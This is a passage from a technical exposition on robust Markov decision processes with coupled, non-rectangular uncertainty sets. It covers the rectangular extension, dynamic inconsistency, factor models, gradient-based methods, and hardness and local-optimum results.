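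So a stationary policy can be optimal from A or from B, but not from both. A policy with memory can be optimal from both, because in B it can take action 2 if it came from A and toss a coin if it started in B. Grand-Clément shows that, whatever the shape of the uncertainty set, some policy with memory is optimal from every starting state. This policy combines a set of policies, one for each state, that are each optimal when the process starts in that state. It looks up the first state in the history and follows the corresponding policy for the rest of the run.

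But the combined policy need not be optimal from a mixture of starting states. If the process starts in A or B with probability ½ each, it guarantees 7/192, or about 0.036, while the best guarantee is 1/24, or about 0.042. One way to reach the best guarantee is to keep action 2 for runs that come from A, and take action 1 with probability 7/16 instead of ½ in runs that start in B. This slight preference for action 2 does better when p is high, which is when the runs from A do badly. Being optimal from A and from B separately fixes the behaviour in B, so no policy of any kind can also be optimal from the mixture.

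The starting state can determine whether memory is necessary. Grand-Clément and colleagues mention a six-state instance in which the only optimal policy is history-dependent from one starting state and stationary from another.

### Convergence to the wrong problem

A programmer who applies the robust greedy step to a set with shared unknowns will see nothing unusual. The method looks for values that satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

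v(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P in U of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The equation has exactly one solution. Value iteration converges to it, as it does for a fixed policy, and each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ. Grand-Clément points out that this holds even if the set is not rectangular.

The shape of U does affect what the solution means. The minimisation in each state uses only the transition probabilities out of that state, so minimisations in different states may pick different models. The algorithm never checks whether one model in U could have produced all the choices. The rectangular extension of U is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the shared-parameter example, the extension gives s₀ its own p and s₁ its own p′. It allows the same probabilities out of each state as U does, so every minimisation has the same result, and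 the two sets have the same robust Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the state-by-state equation always gives the worst-case return over the extension, whichever of the two sets the user intended.

In the instance with states A to E, if all values start at zero, the largest error is initially 4/3. Each sweep divides it by four, so it is below 0.002 after five sweeps. The values of A and B stay at 0 throughout. The calculation converges by every ordinary measure, but the policy it returns tosses a coin in B and so guarantees only 0 from A, while another policy guarantees 0.073.

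Because the extension contains U, the policy's value is at least the computed value under every model in U, so the guarantee holds. But the guarantee may be lower than necessary, by an amount that depends on which models the extension adds.

State-by-state evaluation can also rank policies in the wrong order. In the shared-parameter example, it gives the greedy policy a value of 0 from the even start, which is correct. It gives the hedge a value of −¼, because it uses p = 1 in s₀ and p = 0 in s₁ at the same time. The hedge's true guarantee is ¼, so someone who compared the two policies by this method would discard the better one.

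Evaluating the returned policy properly over U is also not enough to catch the mistake. In both examples, the greedy policy's proper worst-case return is 0, as the algorithm reported. The mistake is in the values of the policies it rejected, which nobody would normally recompute.

A different check catches this failure by testing whether the policy is optimal for one of its worst models. If it is, no other policy has a higher guarantee, because no other policy earns more under that model. From the even start, the greedy policy's only worst model is p = 1, where the best action in s₁ is action 2, so the greedy policy fails the check. The hedge earns the same under every p, so p = ½ is one of its worst models, and it passes because it is optimal for p = ½. A policy that fails the check may still have the highest guarantee, since for some coupled sets even the best policy fails.

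Non-rectangular sets also arise when the objective is the long-run average reward per step. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes it as generally unclear whether the robust value has any tractable dynamic-programming form in such problems.

### Changing the plan on arrival

We can build the even start in the shared-parameter example into the process by adding an initial state from which a fair coin leads to s₀ or s₁, and ending the process after one decision. We ignore discounting, which would only rescale the numbers. The decision maker now plans from a single, known starting state. The best plan is x = 1 and y = ½, which guarantees ¼.

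Suppose the coin leads to s₁, and the decision maker reconsiders the problem with the same uncertainty about p. The plan is to toss a coin between the two actions, which now has a worst case of −½. Taking action 1 has a worst case of 0. If the decision maker reapplies the worst-case rule, they will abandon the plan and take action 1.

The first coin was fair whatever p is, so its result gives the decision maker no information about p. The plan accepted a risk in s₁ because it offset a risk in s₀, but after the coin has landed, s₀ no longer matters and there is no risk left to offset.

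Decision theorists call a rule dynamically consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best as it unfolds. Maximising an expected return under one known model has this property, because the return from the start is a weighted average of the returns from later states. Improving the plan in a later state can only raise the average. The minimum over models breaks this link. If f₀(p) and f₁(p) are the expected rewards of a plan in s₀ and s₁, then

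min over p of ½[f₀(p) + f₁(p)] ≥ ½ min over p of f₀(p) + ½ min over p of f₁(p).

For the hedge, the left side is ¼ and the right side, which dynamic programming uses, is −¼. The two sides are equal if one p minimises both functions, or if the adversary may choose a separate p for each.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in models of people who have several probability distributions in mind and judge each option by the lowest expected utility among them. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) showed that if such preferences are dynamically consistent when people update each distribution by Bayes' rule, the set of distributions must have a product form. Any belief in the set about the next piece of news can then be combined with any belief in the set about what follows it. They called this property rectangularity. Grand-Clément and colleagues credit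 the word's use for robust decision processes to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, where it describes a product over states.

A version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows a possible drawback of the product form. Of the urn's 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and only later reveals its colour. One bet pays 1 if the ball is red or green, and another pays 1 if it is blue or green.

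Before the draw, the second bet has a known ⅔ chance of winning, since 60 of the balls are blue or green. The first bet's chance could be as low as ⅓, if there are no green balls, so the worst-case rule prefers the second. If the announcement is "not green", the chance of red is between ⅓ and 1 and the chance of blue is between 0 and ⅔, so the rule prefers the first bet. If the announcement is "green", both bets pay. The rule therefore strictly prefers the second bet before the draw, even though it would not prefer it after either announcement.

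Green balls correspond to s₀ here. Having few green balls hurts the second bet, but it also means there are many blue ones, which helps it. Once the bettor knows the ball is not green, this compensation disappears. Unlike the coin, the announcement carries some information about the urn, but the preference reverses for the same reason.

Making the set rectangular restores consistency. The chance of green can then be anything from 0 to ⅔ and, independently, the chance of red among the remaining balls can be anything from ⅓ to 1. The first bet now guarantees ⅓ and the second guarantees 0, so the rule ranks the first bet higher both before and after the announcement. But the enlarged set includes models in which the chance of red is as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, even though we know it is ⅓.

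If we keep the original set, there are two ways to respond when the plan and the later calculation disagree. One is to commit to the plan, because it gives the best guarantee on the return from the starting distribution, which is the objective of the robust problem. A decision maker who knows at the start that they will re-optimise in s₁ can guarantee only 0 instead of ¼. They would give up a return of almost ¼ to be prevented from reconsidering, or to have to choose before learning where the coin had led. Free information never harms a decision maker in this way if they maximise expected return under a single model.

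Committing to a policy is often easy for a machine, because an engineer computes the policy once and installs it, and the software doesn't have to solve the problem again in s₁. The case for committing is strongest if the process runs many times with the same unknown p. About half of the runs then go through s₀ and half through s₁, and the hedge earns about ¼ per run whatever p is. The greedy policy earns nothing on average if p is 1.

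The other reply is to re-optimise, because once the process is in s₁, the possible loss in s₀ should no longer affect the choice. If the process runs only once, the hedge leaves whoever depends on the outcome with a worst case of −½ when 0 was available, and the compensation exists only in a branch that did not occur. This is worse if different people bear the results. If s₀ and s₁ stand for two kinds of patient, for example, the hedge exposes patients of one kind to a possible loss so that the average over both kinds looks safer.

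Re-optimising also removes the dependence on the starting distribution, which may be only a guess. In the shared-parameter example, the best y increases from 0 to 1 as the probability of starting in s₁ increases from ⅓ to 1, so an error in that probability can make the hedge ineffective. If the guarantee has to hold from s₀ and from s₁ separately, the greedy policy x = y = 1 is correct.

The choice depends on what the guarantee is for. If the starting distribution is known and only the overall return matters, as in the robust problem defined at the outset, re-optimising weakens the guarantee without any gain by that measure. But if each state's outcome matters by itself, the average return from the start is the wrong objective, so a better algorithm for maximising it would not help.

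## First repair: enlarging the uncertainty set until the states are independent

The most common repair is to replace U with its rectangular extension, so that the adversary can choose independently in each state and the robust greedy step is valid again. Because the extension contains U, the resulting bound also holds for U.

One can enlarge the set further by letting the adversary choose separately for each action. This simplifies the computation, because a policy that never randomises is then optimal, but it can lower the bound again. In the three-state example with p between 0.45 and 1, a coin toss guaranteed 1/3 because p cancelled out. If each action has its own p, the adversary uses 0.45 against action 1 and 1 against action 2, and the coin toss guarantees only 0.15. The best policy is then to always take action 1, which guarantees 0.30.

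### What the extension costs

In the shared-parameter example, where only the first reward counts, the best guarantee from the even start falls from ¼ to 0. The whole loss comes from choosing the wrong policy, because the greedy policy's actual guarantee is 0.

In other problems, the extension gives the right policy but understates its guarantee. If action 1 were not available in s₁, always taking action 1 in s₀ would be best under either set. This policy earns p/2 on average, so its true guarantee is 0, but the extended set gives −½ because it allows p = 1 in s₀ and p = 0 in s₁. Evaluating the returned policy again over U would correct this error.

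The loss in guaranteed value also depends on how uncertain p is. If p lies within a distance w of one half, the hedge still guarantees ¼. Under the extension, action 1 in s₀ guarantees ½ − w and action 1 in s₁ guarantees 0, so the bound is ¼ − w/2. For p between 0.45 and 0.55, the loss is therefore only 0.025.

### Joint and per-state confidence regions

An uncertainty set built from data can use one confidence region for the whole model or a separate region for each state. Suppose the process starts in one of N equally likely states and moves either to a good state worth 1 or to a bad state worth 0. Under a fixed policy, each starting state has its own probability of reaching the good state, estimated independently with standard error σ. Ignoring discounting, the return is the average of these N probabilities.

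If the errors are roughly normal, the sum of their squares divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution. A joint 95 per cent region is therefore a ball around the estimates whose radius is σ times the square root of that distribution's 95 per cent point. With separate intervals, each must hold with probability 1 − 0.05/N, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5 per cent. In units of σ, this gives:

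| N | Radius of joint region | Half-width of each interval | Largest fall in the average over the joint region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 2.81 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 3.48 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 32.78 | 4.06 | 1.04 |

With separate intervals, the adversary can push every state to its lower limit at once, so the average falls by the full half-width. The joint region allows a larger error in any one state, but to lower the average, the adversary has to spread the error over all N states, which moves each by only the radius divided by √N.

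With 100 states, 100 trials in each and an estimate of one half everywhere, σ is 0.05. The joint region guarantees 0.44 and the separate intervals guarantee 0.33. The rectangular extension of the joint region guarantees nothing, because it lets every state deviate by the full radius of 11.15σ, which is more than one half. So if the algorithm needs a rectangular set, building one from per-state intervals is much better than extending a joint region.

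The shape of the per-state sets also affects the lower bound. In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik fit the shape to the particular problem to raise that bound.

### Factor models

Researchers have also looked for sets that keep some of the coupling and still allow dynamic programming. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust decision processes, gives the example of a patient whose genetics and disease traits affect the chances of moving between many states of health. Goyal and Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe such common influences with a factor model:

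P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′).

Each of the r factors wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known and sum to one for each state and action. The factors are unknown, and the adversary chooses each one independently from its own set Wᵢ. The resulting uncertainty set is called r-rectangular. It couples the states because changing a factor changes the transitions in every state where that factor has weight.

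If rewards depend only on the current state and action, value iteration needs just one minimisation per factor in each sweep:

mᵢ = min over w in Wᵢ of Σₛ′ w(s′) v(s′),
v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) mᵢ ].

In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clément compared the factor policy with one computed from an s-rectangular set. The factor policy had the higher worst-case return and also did better under the estimated model. They concluded that factor sets are less conservative.

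The advantage in the experiments must come from differences in which transition probabilities the two sets allowed in individual states, not from the coupling. The minimisation for mᵢ does not involve the current state, so a factor that is worst for one state is worst for all of them. An adversary who could choose a separate copy of the factor for every state and action would choose the same distribution each time. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, with these rewards, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a factor set as over its rectangular extension.

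For example, suppose state H gives a reward of 1 and state L gives 0. From either state, the next state is H with the same unknown probability w, which is between 0.4 and 0.6. With γ = ½, the worst-case values are 1.4 for H and 0.4 for L. Giving each state its own w doesn't change these values, because w = 0.4 is the worst case for both states.

This changes if the reward depends on the next state. Suppose the process earns 1 each time it switches between H and L. The adversary would now choose a high w in H and a low w in L. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, the worst-case return is 0.98 when both states share w and 0.80 when each has its own. With this reward, the extension is too cautious, but exact evaluation over the factor set also becomes hard.

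Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. His proof uses a network of points in which the probability of moving to any given point doesn't depend on the current one. The process earns 1 whenever it stays put or moves between two unlinked points. The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. If that group has k points, the process stays put with probability 1/k, and with γ = ½ and no reward for the first move, the return is also 1/k. Computing the worst case therefore gives the size of the largest such group, and finding that size is a well-known NP-hard problem.

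### What the equivalence leaves

The result of Grand-Clément and colleagues goes beyond factor models. State-by-state evaluation is correct for every policy exactly when each policy has a single model in the set that is worst in all states at once. Among closed, convex sets, only rectangular ones have this property when rewards are unrestricted. If rewards don't depend on the next state, some other sets have it too, including factor models whose weights also vary independently from state to state, and sets in which some states follow a factor model while the rest are independent. But for all of them, evaluation gives the same result as over the rectangular extension.

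This removes much of the appeal of these sets, which were meant to be less cautious than rectangular ones, but they can still be useful for describing the data. Suppose the 100 states in the earlier calculation are known to share one probability of reaching the good state. Their 10,000 trials then all estimate that probability, with a standard error of 0.005 and a 95 per cent interval of about 0.49 to 0.51. Even if each state gets its own copy of this interval, the guarantee is 0.49, compared with 0.33 for separate estimates. The improvement comes entirely from pooling the data, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the states share a factor.

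Many shared unknowns do not fit a factor model. In the instance with states A to E, p is the probability of going from A to B and also of going from B to D. The two states need different factors because they lead to different places, but these factors must change together, which an r-rectangular set does not allow. The friction of a joint usually causes the same problem because it affects many movements with different destinations.

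### Limiting the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from an estimated model and a set of possible deviations for each state, but allow at most D states to deviate. If deviations are rare and independent, it is unlikely that many states deviate at once. Let A be the expected number of deviations, and let ℓ = ln(1/δ). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is no more than

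A + (ℓ/3)[1 + √(1 + 18A/ℓ)].

For 100 states that each deviate with probability 0.05, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is 11.6, so D can be 11. A rectangular set would let all 100 deviate.

If the adversary fixes the deviations in advance and the decision maker can't observe them, finding the best policy is NP-hard. The problem is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. Mannor and colleagues also solve a version with uncertain transitions, in which the adversary decides during the run when to deviate, and the decision maker observes each deviation after acting. D then limits the number of steps with a deviation, so the same state can deviate more than once.

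The algorithm adds the number of remaining deviations, d, to the state and works backwards from the last step. For each action, it takes the lower of two values: the value if the adversary follows the estimated model and keeps d deviations, and the value if the adversary makes the worst deviation and keeps d − 1. It then chooses the action with the highest such value. The extra work is modest, because computing time grows roughly in proportion to D.

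Suppose a safe action always earns 0.7, while a risky one earns 1 normally and 0 if the adversary deviates. Over ten steps, a rectangular set allows a deviation at every step, so the best policy is to play safe and earn 7. If only one deviation is possible, always taking the risk guarantees 9. The best action can also depend on whether the deviation has already happened. With three steps left and the deviation still possible, playing safe guarantees 2.1 and always taking the risk guarantees 2. If the deviation has already happened, always taking the risk earns 3.

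This requires the decision maker to recognise a deviation. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see a storm. But if a deviation only changes the probability of an ordinary event, a single outcome may not reveal it, and the policy cannot count how many deviations have occurred.

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) introduced a more general class of uncertainty sets than the one in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. Suppose the decision maker learns the true transition probabilities in some states. This may rule out some possibilities for the remaining states. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most k different sets of possibilities can result. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning the probabilities in one state rules out nothing in the others. With at most D deviations, k is D + 1, because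 the remaining possibilities depend only on how many deviations are left, which ranges from 0 to D.

The algorithm adds the current set of remaining possibilities to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. It applies to a finite number of steps in which no state recurs, and it again assumes that the decision maker observes the actual probabilities after each step. Grand-Clément and colleagues exclude these sets from their equivalence result for this reason.

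The number k can also be very large. With ten simulators, the decision maker could learn enough to narrow them to any non-empty subset, so k can be as high as 1,023. In the shared-parameter example, learning the probabilities in s₀ reveals p exactly. Since p can take infinitely many values, no finite k is enough.

### Constraints on whole runs

In *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Tirinzoni and co-authors instead choose features of the process, such as the energy each move uses, and record their average totals over runs of a known reference policy. The uncertainty set contains the models under which that policy's expected totals are close to the recorded ones. Each total adds up contributions from many states, so a model that raises one state's contribution must lower another's to keep the total close to its recorded value.

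A single constraint of this kind can be enough to restore the lost coupling. Suppose s₀ and s₁ in the shared-parameter example have separate probabilities p₀ and p₁. Only the first move matters in this example, so let the feature be +1 if that move goes from s₀ to s₁, −1 if it goes from s₁ to s₃, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the reference policy always takes action 1. In s₁ this action earns nothing whatever p₁ is, but it leads to s₃ with probability p₁. The process starts in s₀ or s₁ with equal probability, so the expected value of the feature is ½(p₀ − p₁). Requiring this value to be 0 makes the two probabilities equal, and the best guarantee is ¼ again.

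The computation is harder, however. Tirinzoni and co-authors reduce the robust problem to finding the policy with the best average performance on a mixture of decision processes, where the true model is drawn at random. Grand-Clément notes that this problem is intractable in general, even with only two possible models.

### When to use the extension

The extension is a good choice if the uncertainty in each state is small, or if the unknowns in different states are unrelated. It also leaves the worst case unchanged if one value of a shared unknown is worst in every state. For example, if more friction does harm in every state, the adversary will choose the highest friction in all of them, even when it could choose a different value in each.

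A warning sign is that the adversary chose different values of the shared unknown in different states of the extended problem. Checking for this should include the actions that the policy rejected. In the shared-parameter example, the greedy policy's own worst case shows no contradiction, because action 1 in s₁ earns nothing whatever p is. The contradiction appears only for the rejected action 2, whose worst case is p = 0, while the worst case for action 1 in s₀ is p = 1.

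A contradiction does not show how far the extension's bound falls below the best return a policy can guarantee over U, but ordinary dynamic programming can limit the size of this gap. No policy can guarantee more than the optimal return under any one model in U. The gap is therefore at most the difference found by solving the problem for several models in U, taking the lowest optimal return, and subtracting the extension's bound. In the shared-parameter example, the optimal return is ½ for p = 0 and p = 1 but only ¼ for p = ½, so the gap is at most ¼. If the difference is small, a more complicated method can improve the bound only slightly. If it is large, such a method is worth trying, although there may be no policy that guarantees the lowest optimal return.

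## Second repair: gradient ascent on the worst-case return

The rectangular extension makes dynamic programming work again by giving up the coupling between states. Another option is to keep U as it is and stop improving the policy state by state. The worst-case return is then a function of the policy's action probabilities, and gradient ascent can increase it in small steps.

In each round, the program finds a worst model for the current policy and computes how the return under that model changes with each action probability. It then moves the probabilities a short way in the direction that increases the return. Alternating best responses instead switch straight to the optimal policy for that model, which is why they miss the hedge in the shared-parameter example.

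### Why the gradient under the worst model is enough

For a single model P, the policy gradient theorem gives the rate at which the return changes with each action probability:

∂R(π, P) / ∂π(a | s) = d(s) Q(s, a).

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to s from the actual starting distribution, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in s and following π afterwards. Greedy improvement compares the values Q within each state and ignores d. The gradient weights each state by its visits, so it measures the effect on the overall return. Its values of d and Q also come from a single model in U, so it never combines p = 1 in s₀ with p = 0 in s₁. If a step leaves the action probabilities in some state negative or not summing to one, the program replaces them with the nearest valid ones.

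The formula holds the model fixed, although the adversary will respond to the new policy. Danskin's theorem explains why this does no harm if the steps are small. Write F(π) for the worst-case return, P* for a worst model of π, and g for the gradient under P*. After a small change h in the policy, the worst-case return is at most the return under P*, so

F(π + h) ≤ R(π + h, P*) ≈ F(π) + ⟨g, h⟩.

For the other direction, let P_h be a worst model for π + h, and let g_h be the gradient at π under P_h. Since π earns at least F(π) under P_h,

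F(π + h) = R(π + h, P_h) ≈ R(π, P_h) + ⟨g_h, h⟩ ≥ F(π) + ⟨g_h, h⟩.

If P* is the only worst model, P_h approaches P* as h shrinks, so g_h approaches g and the two bounds meet. The adversary's response therefore lowers the return by less than any fixed fraction of the step once h is small enough, and g is the gradient of F.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of models, and a return whose gradient changes smoothly with the policy and continuously with the model. The discounted return of a stationary policy meets the conditions on the gradient, so U can be any closed set, even a short list of simulators. A more serious problem is that the worst model may not be unique. If several models tie, the worst-case return gains only the smallest of their individual gains from a small step, so a step along one model's gradient can lower it.

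### The shared-parameter example

With x = 1, the worst-case return from the even start is min{y/2, (1 − y)/2}, where y is the probability of action 1 in s₁. The greedy policy has y = 1. Its worst model is p = 1, which gives a return of (1 − y)/2. The slope in y is −½, so the program lowers y. With moves of 0.2, it proceeds as follows.

| Round | y | Worst p | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
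| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

From here y alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, on either side of the best policy. Shrinking the moves over time fixes this. If the k-th move has length 0.4/k, y goes through 0.6, 0.4, 0.53 and 0.43, and after k moves the guarantee is within 0.2/k of ¼. But the moves must not shrink too fast. Moves of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on total only 0.4, so y never gets below 0.6 and the guarantee never exceeds 0.2.

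The slope stays at ½ or −½ however close y gets to the optimum, so a program that stops only when the gradient is small will never stop. At y = ½, every p is a worst model, and the slopes under the different models range from −½ to ½. The convergence theory therefore uses a smoothed version of the objective, the Moreau envelope, whose gradient shrinks near such a kink.

Gradient ascent also repairs the failure in the instance with states A to E. The robust greedy policy tosses a coin in B, and its worst model from A is p = 1. Under that model, the return rises as action 1 in B becomes less likely, so the program lowers that action's probability until it reaches 0. The guarantee is then 0.073, the best possible.

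In both examples, the return under any fixed p is linear in the action probabilities that matter. The worst-case return is then a minimum of linear functions, which has no local peak below its highest point, so a program that keeps climbing must reach the optimum. In longer processes, the probabilities of successive actions multiply, and the worst-case return can have lower local peaks.

### Two ways to look for a worst model

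Each round requires finding a worst model, which can be NP-hard when the states share unknowns. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) presents two searches for this step. It describes the uncertainty set by m unknown numbers, and each transition probability is a linear function of these numbers plus a constant. In the shared-parameter example, m is 1.

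Both searches use the adversary's gradient. Raising P(s′ | s, a) changes the return at a rate equal to the discounted visits to s with action a, multiplied by r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′). A search that only moved the unknowns in the direction that lowers the return could stop at a local minimum and miss a worse model.

Their randomised search, projected Langevin dynamics, adds Gaussian noise to every step and then moves the result back into the set if it has left it. After many steps, the unknowns approximately follow a distribution with density proportional to exp(−R/τ), where R is the return and τ is a temperature that controls the amount of noise. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability lies close to the worst models. Li and colleagues prove that the expected return of the final model comes within ε of the true worst case, but the number of steps in their guarantee is proportional to

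exp(c mᵇ) / εᵃ, with a > 4, b > 1 and c > 0.

The cost is thus exponential in a power of the number of unknowns, as one would expect for an NP-hard problem.

The deterministic search takes less computation. In each round, it replaces the return by its linear approximation around the current model, finds the model in U that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. If U is convex, the minimisation is a convex problem. Li and colleagues call the method conservative policy iteration, because it applies Kakade and Langford's cautious mixing to the adversary. With costs between 0 and 1, it stops within 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) rounds, regardless of the number of states or unknowns.

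It can stop at a local minimum, however. The bound on its error is

C(2ε + Δ),

where C is the largest factor by which the discounted visits to a state can differ between two models. Δ measures how far U is from being rectangular. To compute it, take the linear approximation at some model in U, and subtract its minimum over the rectangular extension from its minimum over U. Δ is the largest such difference over all models in U. It is 0 for an s-rectangular set, where the search is therefore reliable. The proof also requires every state to be reachable from every other under all models in the extension, which rules out absorbing states.

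The hedge in the shared-parameter example shows how loose this bound can be. With x = 1 and y = ½, raising p in s₀ lowers the return at a rate of ½, and raising it in s₁ raises the return at the same rate. With one shared p, these effects cancel and the return is the same for every p, so the search would make no error. But Δ is still ½, because separate values of p in the two states could lower the return by ½.

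This is because the proof compares the model the search finds with the worst model in the rectangular extension. The bound can be small only if the extension would hardly lower this policy's guarantee, and in that case the first repair would have evaluated the policy almost correctly.

Li and colleagues tested both searches on a grid of 25 cells, with an agent that moves at random and incurs a high cost in one corner. With a rectangular set, both searches found the same worst-case cost. With a small ellipsoidal set that coupled the states, the randomised search found models with higher costs, and on grids of four cells its result was up to 80 per cent higher. The randomised search was also faster, averaging 310 to 429 seconds depending on the set, while the other search averaged 499 to 1,950 seconds.

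These results show that the deterministic search can miss the worst case by a wide margin, but not that the randomised search finds it. The ellipsoid had 2,400 dimensions and the search took 100 steps, far too few for a guarantee that needs exponentially many.

### Combining the search with policy steps

For the full problem, Li and colleagues use an actor-critic scheme. In each round, the critic searches for a model within ε of the worst case for the current policy, and the actor takes one projected gradient step against that model. They state that the average shortfall from the optimum over K rounds falls in proportion to K^(−1/4), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. Reducing the error tenfold would take 10,000 times as many rounds, each with its own search for a worst model.

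The scheme was tested on a machine that wears out through eight conditions and has two repair states. The decision maker can repair it or do nothing, and knows the transition probabilities only from a history of n observations. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoidal confidence region that couples the states. In large samples, it is about the smallest region with the required confidence. The comparison method is Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's approximation for the same kind of set. The figures below give the costs of the resulting policies under the true probabilities, with 25 unknowns. Each range covers four confidence levels from 80 to 99 per cent, and the lowest possible cost is 5.98.

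| Observations | Actor-critic scheme | Earlier approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.48–8.40 | 13.44–19.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.27–6.96 | 8.45–10.60 |
| 2,500 | 6.08–6.36 | 6.55–8.47 |
| 5,000 | 6.23–6.49 | 6.50–6.64 |

With few data, the gradient scheme was clearly better. When the machine's structure left only five unknowns, both methods had costs between 5.99 and 6.06. In earlier tests by Wiesemann and colleagues, policies computed from the s-rectangular extension cost up to 30 per cent more than those from the approximation, so keeping the coupled set can bring a real gain.

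But the table reports costs under the true model, while the theorem concerns the worst-case cost. A policy can do well in the table without being optimal in the worst case. The results are also erratic. With 500 observations, the cost was 8.40 at 90 per cent confidence and 6.48 at 95 per cent, which suggests that chance in the search affected the policy.

### A local optimum with two models

The step from "no small change helps" to "the policy is optimal" requires a property called gradient dominance, or subgradient dominance if the function has kinks. Under this property, a policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement predicted from the slope, so a policy that no small change can improve must be optimal.

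For a single known model, the property follows from the gradient formula. If no small change to the policy improves the return, then no action is better than the policy's current ones in any state that the process visits. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, this holds in all states, so the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal.

Several papers extended the property to the worst-case return over general uncertainty sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this was a mistake, using a counterexample with only two models, and corrects an earlier paper by Kitamura.

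The process has a left state, a right state and a toll state, which has a cost of 1. In the first model the left side is exposed and the right side is safe, and in the second model the sides are swapped. From either side, action 1 leads to the exposed side. Action 2 leads from the exposed side to the toll state, and on the safe side it leaves the state unchanged. The toll state leads to the safe side. The process starts on the left or the right with probability 0.45 each and in the toll state with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

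A policy that always takes action 1 stays on the exposed side and never reaches the toll state again. Its cost is the unavoidable 0.1 under both models. A policy that always takes action 2 incurs the toll once more if it starts on the exposed side, so its cost is 0.1 + 0.45 · 0.9 = 0.505.

Suppose the second policy takes action 1 on the left with a small probability ε. If the left side is exposed, this only postpones the toll, which lowers the cost by about 0.04ε. If the left side is safe, it moves the process from safety towards the toll state, which raises the cost by about 7.3ε. The worst-case cost therefore rises. The same happens on the right, and small changes on both sides together don't help either. So the policy with cost 0.505 is a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost, or a local maximum of the worst-case return.

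If action 1 has the same probability on both sides, the worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to about 1.94 as this probability approaches one half, before falling to 0.1. Kitamura and colleagues prove that a gradient method starting from the bad policy with a small step size η never changes an action probability by more than 3η.

The earlier proofs fail when models tie for the worst return. Danskin's theorem then describes the slope through weighted averages of the tied models' gradients. An average can be zero even though no single gradient is, just as 1 and −1 average to 0. The policy is then stuck without being optimal under any of the tied models. Kitamura's earlier proof had treated the set of gradients and the set of their averages as interchangeable.

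The optimality proof by Li and colleagues has a similar gap, because it infers from a small average that one of the gradients must be small. This part of the proof never uses convexity, so the argument would also apply to the counterexample's list of two models, where its conclusion fails. Their reachability condition makes no difference, because a tiny chance of jumping to any state satisfies it and leaves the local optimum in place. Their searches do assume a convex set, so the counterexample does not show that their conclusion is false for convex sets. But the proof supports the 1/ε⁴ rate only for getting near a policy that small changes cannot improve.

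### Hard even when gradients are cheap

A better search over policies cannot remove the difficulty in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal stationary policy for a finite list of models can be NP-hard. This result is different from the hardness of evaluation, because with a finite list the program can evaluate any policy exactly by trying each model in turn.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause gives a required value for each of three variables, and it is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. The decision process has one model per clause. Under a clause's model, the process moves from the start to that clause's state, where the policy picks one of the three variables. It then moves to that variable's state, where the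 policy picks true or false. The value the clause requires leads to a state with no costs, and the other value leads to a state that costs 1 at every step forever.

The clauses share the variables' states, so a stationary policy must give each variable the same value, or the same probabilities, in every clause. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, the policy that follows it has a worst-case cost of 0. If none does, every stationary policy has a worst-case cost of at least ½γ³/(1 − γ), which is 3.645 for γ = 0.9. Tossing a coin in each variable's state has a cost of exactly 3.645 under every model. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can always beat the coin toss, even when a zero-cost policy exists.

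The restriction to stationary policies matters here. A policy with memory could choose the variable's value based on the clause state it had just passed through, and so give each clause the value it requires.

Kitamura and colleagues prove a similar result for sa-rectangular transition models combined with a finite list of cost functions. This case arises when a policy must keep several costs, such as energy use and wear, below their limits under every model. Even deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

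*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also concludes from a hardness theorem that gradient dominance cannot hold for general uncertainty sets.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

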